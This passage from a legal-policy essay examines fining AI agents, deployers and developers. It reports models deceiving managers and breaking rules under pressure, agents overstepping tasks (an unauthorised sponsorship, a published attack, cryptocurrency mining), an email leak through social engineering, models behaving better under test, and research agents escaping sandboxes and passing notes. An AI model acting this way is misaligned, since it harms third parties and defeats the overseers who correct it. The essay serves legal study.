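| $5,000 | $1,250 | $7,500 | No |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

A fine on the agent is therefore a fine on the deployer, capped at the balance the deployer leaves in the agent's account. A deployer that moves the takings out every evening can lower that cap to $500. The approval step becomes worthwhile only at a balance of about $67,000, and no deployer would leave that much in the account just to expose itself to fines.

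A legislature could require each agent's account to hold a minimum balance. If the minimum were $200,000, the deployer would have the same incentive as under a direct fine it could afford. This might be a good way to deal with judgment-proof deployers, although it would also exclude small ones that couldn't tie up that much money. But it would really be a penalty on the deployer, secured by a deposit.

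Arbel and colleagues would let courts make the owner pay more than the company holds in some cases, such as when the owner underfunded it, mixed its assets with their own, ordered the wrongdoing or was negligent. Otherwise they favour limited liability, so the owner can lose only what is in the company. One of their reasons is that making the owner pay has no deterrent effect where no human could practicably have prevented the harm. They overlook that an owner who has to pay for break-ins that no precaution would stop can still run fewer agents or switch to a better model. However, they say they would accept wider liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

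Taking an agent's money could stop it even if the threat of losing the money didn't deter it, because an agent that can't pay for computing power can't run. But it would stop only until someone paid, and a regulator could get the same result by ordering the deployer to switch it off.

The A-corp makes most sense where the company has substantial funds, is likely to operate for a long time and has an owner who rarely interferes. An AI manager might then take precautions that the owner would never have thought of. Whether a fine would lead it to do so is an empirical question.

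### How language models respond to penalties

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader. Under pressure from a simulated manager to perform, it traded on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt made the deception rarer but did not eliminate it.

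*Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), by Biancotti and colleagues, cast language models as the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how willing they were to do this. Regulation, profit expectations and attitudes to risk shifted their choices in the directions economists would predict, though by different amounts in different models.

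*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a newer experiment that varies the fine. Twelve models each play "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system who has to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The prompt mentions a state environmental regulation about certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule costs $2,400 more. The uncertified suppliers also deliver faster and offer better quality.

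The researchers then varied the enforcement described in the prompt: no fine, a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit. They also either ordered the model to use certified suppliers or only told it that a regulation existed. They ran each combination 25 times. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that complied, for the six models with the clearest figures.

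| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

With a command and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in five of those ten and in the other two models. Some of these drops are too small to mean much with 25 runs, but Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and returned to 100% with the large fine. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 obeyed nearly all the time whatever the prompt said about fines, which is not how Lemley and Casey expected machines to treat the law.

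Becker's theory predicts that a company will break the rule when the expected fine is below $2,400, but not that mentioning a fine will reduce compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

A simpler explanation is that the models are responding to the low risk of an audit. In the prompt with the small fine, an audit is also unlikely, so a model that had assumed strict enforcement would have good reason to change its recommendation. Because the experiment changes the fine and the audit risk together, it can't separate the two explanations. A regulator should avoid small fines if they look like prices, but should do more audits if the models are responding to the audit risk.

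Penny has no money, so the company would pay the fine. The models that responded to the size of the fine were therefore responding to a penalty on their deployer. This weakens the case for fining agents, because it suggests that an agent can take a fine into account without owning anything, as long as it works for somebody who would have to pay.

But the deployer can also cancel the effect. When the prompt included a board policy that put cost first, five of the models complied in at most 4% of runs, even with the large fine. A looming deadline was almost as bad. With the neutral wording and the small fine, every model complied in at most 9% of runs. Ordering the models to follow all laws regardless of what users asked brought only Qwen back to 100%. These pressures came from a board and an employee, whom a deployer can control and a court can penalise.

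With the neutral wording and the small fine, telling the agent that a peer company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. Telling it that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was statistically significant in only two models. This is good evidence for publicising fines, although somebody has to tell the agent about them.

In economists' public-goods games, each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot, which benefits the group but costs the player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and language models with and without a stage in which players can punish each other. Punishment raised human contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but the models' contributions fell slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on model size.

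*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models cooperated much more in a version of the game where they could join a group with sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, against 18.3 for humans. But while people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, the models rewarded more often than they punished, and some never punished, so the result is weak evidence that punishment deterred anyone.

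A penalty can limit the harm an agent does without changing its aims. In the marketplace experiment in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), merchant agents lose reputation when customers complain about false claims. The rules forgive a few complaints, since some are mistaken. One language-model merchant had instructions to lie only as much as the rules would forgive. It couldn't judge the limit, made far too many false claims and lost its reputation.

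A perfectly calculating liar would have caused harm of only 0.023 on the study's scale. The language model caused 0.24 to 0.35 under a rule that counted every excess complaint. It caused 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that reacted only when complaints crossed a threshold, because it could keep selling between penalties. The stricter rule seems to have worked mainly by taking away the merchant's customers. A regulator that can't rely on agents to adjust their behaviour might likewise impose small automatic restrictions after each violation instead of an occasional large fine.

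### Penalties in the prompt and changes in training

In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the models responded to a penalty described in the prompt. A person remembers paying a fine, but a model's weights don't change when its company pays one, so the next copy will behave as if nothing had happened unless someone adds the fine to its prompt or stored notes. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a lasting record of past enforcement, such as a peer's recent fine, might make compliance more durable. The AI manager of an A-corp could keep such a record. With an ordinary agent, the deployer decides whether to keep one.

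Training changes the weights, so it can affect every later copy, including those whose prompts mention no penalty. But a court can't train a model, and a fine on an agent's account changes the weights only if the developer responds by retraining the model. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train AIs in simulated A-corps, so that AIs which ignored legal penalties would do worse in training. If this worked, the agent would respond to fines because its developer had trained it to, and the developer could also have trained it not to break into booking systems. Training it to respond to fines might still be worthwhile because it could deter offences that nobody had thought of, but the developer would have to be willing to do it.

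### How the law has treated the idea

In Roman law, enslaved people were not legal persons, but a master could give an enslaved person a fund, the *peculium*, to manage and trade with. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that a creditor could then sue the master. If the deal concerned the fund, the master owed at most what the fund was worth, but if the enslaved person had acted on the master's direct orders, the master owed the whole debt. The master was liable in both cases, so the peculium is a precedent for limiting an owner's liability, not for penalising an agent. The enslaved person, as a human being, also had a great deal to lose, and nobody has shown that an AI agent does.

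The best-known modern proposal came from the European Parliament, which passed a resolution in February 2017 asking the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Arbel and colleagues cite it as suggesting that robots be held liable. But Lemley and Casey, citing a committee report from the month before, say the Parliament recommended against personhood because robots could not pay their debts. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

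Some technologists would rather have agents put up collateral than give them legal status. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) accepts that an agent today cannot be fined "in any meaningful way", but proposes that agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and trade through smart contracts, which are programs that hold a payment and release it once the conditions are met. An agent with no money could offer its reputation score as collateral and lose that score if it defaulted.

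This might work between agents that deal with each other repeatedly. It offers little to a stranger such as the gym, which never agreed to any contract. Xu would also let an agent create its own identity when it starts up, without anyone's approval, so an agent with a ruined reputation could return under a new name, though without a track record. A cash stake is harder to escape, and a regulator can collect it without finding anyone. But someone has to put up the cash, normally the deployer.

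American states have mostly moved away from treating agents as legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that bar AI from legal personhood. These statutes might not rule out an A-corp, in which an AI runs the company but the company is the legal person. Delaware, however, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues find more encouragement for A-corps in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations whose members govern them through software.

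The company that would otherwise have to pay is the party most likely to want an AI to have a separate legal identity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The chatbot only gave information, but an airline could have tried the same argument about an agent that had booked the wrong flight.

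California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. A deployer and a developer may therefore blame each other, but neither can escape liability by blaming the agent. The statute covers lawsuits over harm to a plaintiff, so a legislature that creates a new penalty for agents' misconduct would do well to include a similar rule.

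## Penalising the deployer, on the model of an employer's liability for employees

A deployer is much like an employer. Each hands over a task, sets the limits and cannot watch every step. Under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit within the scope of the job, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. This is a form of vicarious liability, meaning liability for another's wrong without fault of one's own. A similar rule for AI agents would make a company running a booking agent pay for every break-in by the agent, whatever precautions the company had taken.

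### The rule for human employees

A person who sues an employer under this rule must show that an employee committed a wrong, such as negligent driving, within the scope of the job. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, counts a worker as an employee if the employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. The scope of the job covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. The employer need not have ordered the harmful act, so a courier company is liable if its driver speeds and hits a cyclist, even if it told him to obey the speed limit.

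An employer is not liable when the employee is pursuing purely personal business. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English case in which a cart knocked down a pedestrian, the judge told the jury that a master is liable for a servant who goes out of his way while on the master's business, but not for one "on a frolic of his own". Lawyers now call the smaller departure, such as a courier's stop for coffee, a detour. Taking the van to the seaside for the weekend would be a frolic.

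Some courts give more weight to the risks of the business than to the employee's motives. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned the valve wheels on the floating drydock holding it, and part of the dock sank. Although this did nothing for the Coast Guard, Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because it was foreseeable that crew members crossing the dock might damage it. He doubted that the ruling would prevent accidents, though, since the dock's owner could have put locks on the valves. The gym's software supplier was in a similar position to the dock's owner.

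Employers are usually not liable for the misconduct of independent contractors. A homeowner who hires an electrician doesn't normally pay if the electrician carelessly burns down the house next door, because electricians run their own businesses and decide how to do the work. But hirers can be liable if they choose an obviously incompetent contractor, if the work is especially dangerous, or if the law doesn't let anyone hand over the duty involved.

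The US Supreme Court approved a criminal version of the employer's liability rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Fred Pomeroy, the railroad's assistant traffic manager, had arranged illegal rebates for companies that shipped sugar from New York to Detroit. The Elkins Act of 1903 treated anything a railroad's agents did within the scope of their employment as the railroad's own act. The railroad argued that this punished innocent shareholders. The Court replied that corporations carried out most business, and that the government could hardly control them if they were immune from punishment.

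Federal courts later applied this principle to many other crimes, provided the employee meant to benefit the company at least in part. The company can be liable even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), managers had told a hotel's purchasing agent not to join a boycott of certain suppliers. He threatened one of them anyway, partly out of personal annoyance, and the appeals court upheld the company's conviction. A deployer could therefore expect little protection from a system prompt telling its agent to obey the law. English criminal law is narrower and mostly attributes only the acts of senior managers to the company.

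The trial court in *New York Central* fined the railroad $108,000 and its employee Pomeroy $6,000. Respondeat superior makes the employer liable without releasing the employee, and Cheong and colleagues note that human agents stay personally liable for their own negligence or fraud even when they act within their authority. An employee who receives an illegal order therefore has a personal reason to refuse it. An AI agent can't be punished as Pomeroy was, because it has no money of its own and no liberty to lose. A fine on the deployer therefore has to serve the purpose of both fines, unless the employee who configured the agent was also at fault.

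### Why employers pay

Alan Sykes gave the standard economic account in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). If employees could pay any judgment, and could bargain with their employers at no cost, it wouldn't matter which of them the law made liable, because they would agree on the same precautions and adjust wages to share the expense. The rule matters mainly because most employees can't pay. If the law made only the drivers liable, a courier company could keep the profits from fast deliveries while its drivers went bankrupt. An AI agent is the extreme case of an employee who can't pay, so this argument for employer liability is stronger for agents than for people.

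In *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984), Reinier Kraakman gave further reasons why penalties on individuals may not be enough. The law limits how severely it punishes people, and outsiders often can't tell who inside a company was responsible. Identifying the culprit can be much harder with AI agents, because one job may involve dozens of short-lived copies. If the deployer is liable for all of them, the authorities only need to trace the act to the deployer.

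Holding employers liable can reduce harm largely because they can select workers, instruct them, monitor them and change their pay. A deployer has some of these powers over an agent, and in a few respects it has more power than an employer.

Before selecting a model, a deployer can run it through thousands of trial tasks, far more than an employer could ask of a job applicant. The results should carry over fairly well to other copies of the model, since they share the same weights. But models may behave better when they suspect a test, as Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest, so a deployer can't fully rely on its trials or on the developer's published scores.

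An employer can instruct a purchasing clerk not to cancel other people's orders. A deployer can withhold the tool that cancels orders, which is much more reliable than any instruction. But people want agents for open-ended work, which is harder to restrict. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves unclear which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, and whether it may delegate to other agents. A deployer that answers all these questions in advance loses some of the benefit of having an agent.

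Outsiders can also give an agent instructions. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data, such as bank account details and medical records, because someone other than its owner had made a request sound urgent. Fraudsters trick clerks in the same way, and an employer can be liable when a clerk carelessly falls for it. Here too, the deployer can take a good precaution by keeping an agent that reads strangers' messages away from confidential ones.

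A deployer can record everything an agent does, which few employers could do with an employee, but checking the whole record may be impractical. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and a person needed ten seconds to check each one, checking a day's actions would take almost 28 hours. Kolt argues that monitoring may fail for agents because of their speed and scale, and because nobody can interpret their decisions. This is a strong objection to having a person review every action, but a weaker one to requiring approval only for payments, cancellations and attempts to get past a login page, because a reviewer can see that the agent is about to cancel a stranger's booking even if the agent's reason is unclear.

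Wages, promotion and the threat of dismissal give employees a reason to behave well when nobody is watching. A deployer can't cut an agent's pay, and although it can replace the agent, that gives the agent no reason to behave differently beforehand. Kolt's doubts about incentives therefore seem justified. What an agent does unsupervised depends largely on its training, and a deployer that rents a model usually can't retrain it and can only add warnings to the prompt.

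### How a deployer would choose its precautions

Suppose the deployer in the earlier example has two other precautions available besides the approval step. For an extra $60,000 a year, it could rent a safer model that commits half as many break-ins. It could also restrict the agent to the systems of companies that have agreed to accept its bookings. This would lose the deployer $150,000 a year in business but leave only one break-in. With a $200,000 fine and a one-in-four chance of detection, each break-in still costs the deployer $50,000 on average.

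| Precaution | Cost per year | Break-ins left | Average fines per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Safer model | $60,000 | 5 | $250,000 | $310,000 |
| Approval step | $100,000 | 4 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Restricted list of systems | $150,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

A deployer that is liable for every break-in will choose the restricted list. Suppose instead that the law penalises only deployers without an approval step, because the regulator knows of no other precaution. The deployer then adds only that step and has four break-ins a year instead of one. Counting both the harm and the cost of precautions, this is worse by $100,000 a year per deployer, or $100 million across all 1,000. The employer's rule avoids this loss, which is its main advantage, especially while agents are developing so quickly that the best precaution is likely to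 change often.

Fines on deployers will sometimes make developers compete on safety, but a developer will come under less pressure to fix its model's faults if each deployer finds its own way round them. In the same example, once the deployer has restricted its agent, the safer model would prevent only half a break-in a year and save $25,000 in fines, so the deployer won't pay $60,000 for it. Yet fixing the faults once might be cheaper than 1,000 separate restrictions.

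### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. If the law doesn't regard an AI agent as capable of committing a wrong, the deployer has nothing to answer for under this doctrine. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, addressed this problem in a July 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to Solicitors Journal, the taskforce considers vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer may be vicariously liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work.

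If a clerk carelessly tells a booking agent to get customers into full classes by any means, the clerk has been negligent and the employer pays. But if the clerk's instructions were sensible and the agent broke in anyway, no human may have committed a wrong. The company might then be better off with an agent than with a human clerk who did the same thing. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned about this incentive to automate. He proposed treating an algorithm as an employee, for liability purposes, if a company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it.

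The objection could defeat a lawsuit under existing law, but a legislature can remove it with one sentence. The Elkins Act attributed the acts of a railroad's agents to the railroad, and a new statute could likewise attribute an AI agent's acts to its deployer. The statute would then have to state what counts as a violation. The simplest test is whether the act would have been a violation if a human employee had done it with the same information.

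This model is harder to apply to offences that require intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that a law which depends on intention may exempt harm done through AI. They propose judging AI programs by objective standards, for instance by presuming that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or by requiring reasonable care. Under the presumption, an agent that cancels a stranger's booking would count as intending that the stranger lose the place. In practice, this means holding the people and companies that use the programs to those standards.

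Courts have sometimes relied on the programmer's intent when the software had none. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software made contracts at about 250 times the market price. According to Solicitors Journal, most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the one the programmer had when writing the program. This worked for deterministic software, whose responses follow from rules that somebody wrote. Nobody wrote a rule telling the gym agent to cancel a stranger's place, so Ayres and Balkin's approach seems more promising. Their approach is easier to accept when the penalty is a fine on a company than when it is a prison sentence, because a presumption about what software intended is weak evidence that its user deserves prison.

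Herbosch is less worried about the gap. He argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. He says uncertainty about what caused a harm is not new, because courts already face it in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with proper treatment. If he is right, a victim can often sue a careless deployer for its own negligence and won't need vicarious liability. But a negligence claim would fail against a deployer that did everything a court would expect and still overlooked a better precaution, such as the restricted list in the example.

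### Agents that depart from their task

An agent may do something so far from its task that the deployer can plausibly call it a frolic. Under the framework for such cases in Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), a court would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the steps, Yao draws on the control test for independent contractors. If the agent changed its own intermediate goals or took unvetted actions without checking with the user, Yao calls it "autonomous drift" and draws on the doctrine of frolic and detour, along with strict product liability.

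In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats this as a case where the user set the goal and the agent chose the steps, and asks whether the sponsorship was ever part of a plan they shared. That is a sensible question for a contract dispute, but it has less bearing on penalties, because Heyneman bore much of the cost himself and already has a good reason to restrict his next agent.

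In another case, an autonomous coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and had not read the post. Writing about its work was part of the agent's job, and like Hilton's purchasing agent, it seems to have done its job in a harmful way. Under the ordinary rule for employees, the attack would probably fall within the scope of the job, even if the operator had not asked for it.

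*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, mentions an agent that started diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. This is a stronger candidate for a frolic. An employee who did this for personal gain would be on a frolic, and the employer could raise that as a defence, but the employee would still be liable. If courts applied the frolic rule unchanged to AI agents, the agent couldn't pay and the deployer wouldn't have to, so nobody would pay unless the developer did. A deployer could also write a narrow job description, give its agent broad access and then call every break-in a frolic.

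Sykes suggested a better test for such cases in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (1988), namely whether the employment made the wrong more likely. A courier on a weekend trip might have had the same accident in his own car, so the job contributed little. An AI agent runs because a deployer started it, pays for its computing power and gave it access, and without these the harm would not have happened. By this test, almost nothing an agent does is a frolic. The main exception is an agent that a criminal has stolen or taken over completely, which is more like a stolen van, though even then the deployer might be at fault for failing to secure it.

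Yao's logs would still be useful for showing whether the instruction that led to the harm came from the user, the company that configured the agent or an outsider. If the agent broke a clear and well-enforced limit, the deployer could also use the logs as evidence when claiming its money back from the developer.

### Agents with more than one principal

Under the Restatement's definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, an agent and its principal must both consent, and the agent must act subject to the principal's control. An AI agent can't consent in a legal sense, and several parties control it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers have persistent and extensive influence over an agent, much of it hidden, even while the agent is supposed to be acting for its user. Lee would adapt agency law to deal with such "shadow principals". But Cheong and colleagues conclude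 that respondeat superior doesn't fit AI agents, whose behaviour is shaped jointly by the companies that train, host and configure them and the people who use them.

Cheong and colleagues mainly consider people who use an agent supplied by a company, and discuss respondeat superior as a way to hold that company responsible. The doctrine fits that case poorly because the agent is supposed to be working for the user rather than the company. A gym chain that runs an agent for its own profit looks much more like an ordinary employer. The chain decides what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and when it has to stop.

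Two companies can also be liable for the same worker's conduct. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in a factory and caused a flood. One company employed him and another was helping to supervise him on site. The English Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable because both had been entitled to control what he was doing, and it split the damages equally between them. By analogy, the developer's influence over an agent isn't a reason to release the deployer. But a fine on the deployer alone leaves out the developer, which has a lot of influence, and the deployer will sometimes pay for a fault in the model's training.

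The objection succeeds when the supposed deployer controls almost nothing. A taxi passenger chooses the destination but doesn't pay for the driver's crash, because the passenger has no say in how the driver works. Many users of ready-made personal agents are in a similar position, since they control little beyond the request. Fining them might reduce how much they use the agent, but they can do little to make it safer. Andrew, who ran OpenClaw himself, could have done more to make it safer.

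A business that hires a booking service might argue that it is not liable because the supplier is an independent contractor. This argument has some merit if the supplier is large and solvent and chooses the model and its permissions, and a regulator could then treat the supplier as the deployer. If the supplier has few assets, the arrangement would mainly be a way to avoid fines. A legislature could prevent this by making the business liable too unless it had checked that the supplier could pay.

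### What regulators and official bodies have said

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has come closest to adopting the employer's rule. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

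A deployer can take the precautions in the guidance. It says businesses should give an agent suitable data and prompts, test it before use, have a person check its decisions regularly, and fix problems quickly. The CMA calls providing the data and prompts "training", but a business can do this without changing the model's weights. A business that buys its agent from a supplier should check that the supplier has done the work.

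Consumer law, however, protects only the customers of a business, so it would apply when an agent wrongly refuses a refund but probably not when it breaks into another company's booking system. A legislature that wanted deployers to answer for harm to strangers would have to extend the rule.

It is also less clear how the rule applies to personal agents, where the person giving the instructions is a consumer. Four British regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal agents. The regulators followed it on 16 November with a letter to ministers, which the DRCF says also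 sets out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

A week later Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The CMA (2026) said the same day that consumer law applies to Muse, so Meta must give customers clear information and fair terms. Here the regulators are dealing with the supplier, not the person who gives the agent its task. That seems right for people in the position of a taxi passenger, but it again protects the agent's users better than the strangers the agent affects.

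The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce deals with private lawsuits, not fines. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, and the Ministry of Justice supports it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). In its July statement, the taskforce concluded that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime for AI (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement isn't binding, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*).

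Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) points out that the final version says more than the draft did about non-delegable duties. These are duties that a party keeps even when it hands the work to somebody else, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. They could make some deployers liable for breaching their own duty, without treating the AI as an employee. But they mostly protect people in the deployer's care, so they would not help the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

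Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson regards agents as tools and resists descriptions of them as actors that "break loose". Ferguson said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions.

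This is hard to accept as a general claim. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack a real software project. Ferguson might reply that the agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set. In that sense most agents follow instructions, as does a courier who speeds to deliver a parcel on time. The rule of employer's liability doesn't require an answer to this question, because an employer is liable for how an employee carries out the job as well as for the orders it gives.

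Ferguson's remarks also leave it unclear who would be penalised. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, describes him as placing accountability on human operators, while Hennis notes that Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. His record suggests he is somewhat reluctant to penalise developers for what their customers do. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Ferguson dissented two years earlier when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool because others could misuse it stretched the agency's authority and might discourage innovation. All of this is weak evidence of what the FTC will do, since a conference speech isn't a rule.

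Financial regulators elsewhere have been more definite. Solicitors Journal quotes the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's position that a bank's board and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". This gives a regulator named people to question when an agent makes an unlawful trade, and they can partly fill the role Pomeroy had in the railroad case. It doesn't settle who must compensate a customer.

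Singapore's discussion paper covers only civil liability and records the views of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry. Most thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, although victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong. They left open who should bear a loss when everyone took the relevant safeguards and the agent still did something unforeseeable. They also discussed strict liability, which could spare victims a complicated dispute over fault but might expose companies to liability without clear limits and make other parties less careful.

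Under respondeat superior, an employer bears the losses its employees cause within the scope of their jobs. This rule settles, for human employees, the question that the Singapore group left open. It would also suit a company that runs agents for profit and can restrict what they do, provided the company can afford the fines. The worry about other parties is reasonable, because the gym's software supplier might never fix its security hole if it could always recover its losses from deployers. Courts can address this by reducing a careless victim's damages. A fine paid to the state doesn't create the problem, since the supplier receives none of it.

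## Penalising the developer

A deployer can restrict what its agent has access to, but if the underlying model tends to break into other people's systems, only the developer can try to remove that tendency. In the invented example, 1,000 deployers run booking agents on one model. Suppose retraining the model would cost the developer $25 million a year and halve the break-ins from 10,000 to 5,000. Preventing each break-in this way would cost $5,000, compared with nearly $17,000 through a deployer's approval step. If the developer were fined $200,000 for each detected break-in, retraining would save it $250 million a year on average.

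The developer is clearly the better target on these numbers, provided that retraining changes what agents do for real customers. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

### What only the developer can change

A developer decides which behaviour to reward in training, what to test for, which requests the model should refuse and whether to release it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it.

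*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

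This is another reason for a regulator not to base fines on test scores. The easiest way for a developer to improve a score may be to train the model on material like the test, which wouldn't make the model much safer.

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Suppose the $25 million of retraining halves break-ins on the developer's own tests but prevents only one in ten real break-ins. Preventing each real break-in then costs $25,000, more than it does with the approval step. Retraining is cheaper than the approval step only if it prevents more than 15% of real break-ins.

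It would still be worth doing at 10%, since each break-in does $50,000 of harm. A developer that pays for real break-ins also has a reason to find out which kinds of training carry over to real use, which an outside regulator can't easily learn.

Developers often object that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have trained Claude on one gym's waiting-list rules. But a developer can train a model to stop and ask whenever a system blocks it, which would cover gyms and banks alike. The objection is stronger where the harm depends on something only the deployer knows, such as whether a database holds test data or a hospital's live records. If a developer had to pay for those mistakes, its only option might be to raise prices for everyone, including careful deployers.

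Open-weight models are a harder case, because the developer loses control of the copies and anyone with some skill can retrain them not to refuse harmful requests. A fine for later misuse can therefore affect only what the developer does before release, including whether it releases the model at all. Since the developer may earn little from free copies, even a modest expected fine could stop a release that would have done far more good than harm. Penalising developers that release open weights without testing how easily users can remove the safeguards would probably be better, because developers still control whether they test before release.

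### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it didn't plan to release. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and for many tasks it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. The security team fixed the flaws it knew about, and the company resumed its cyber-security tests.

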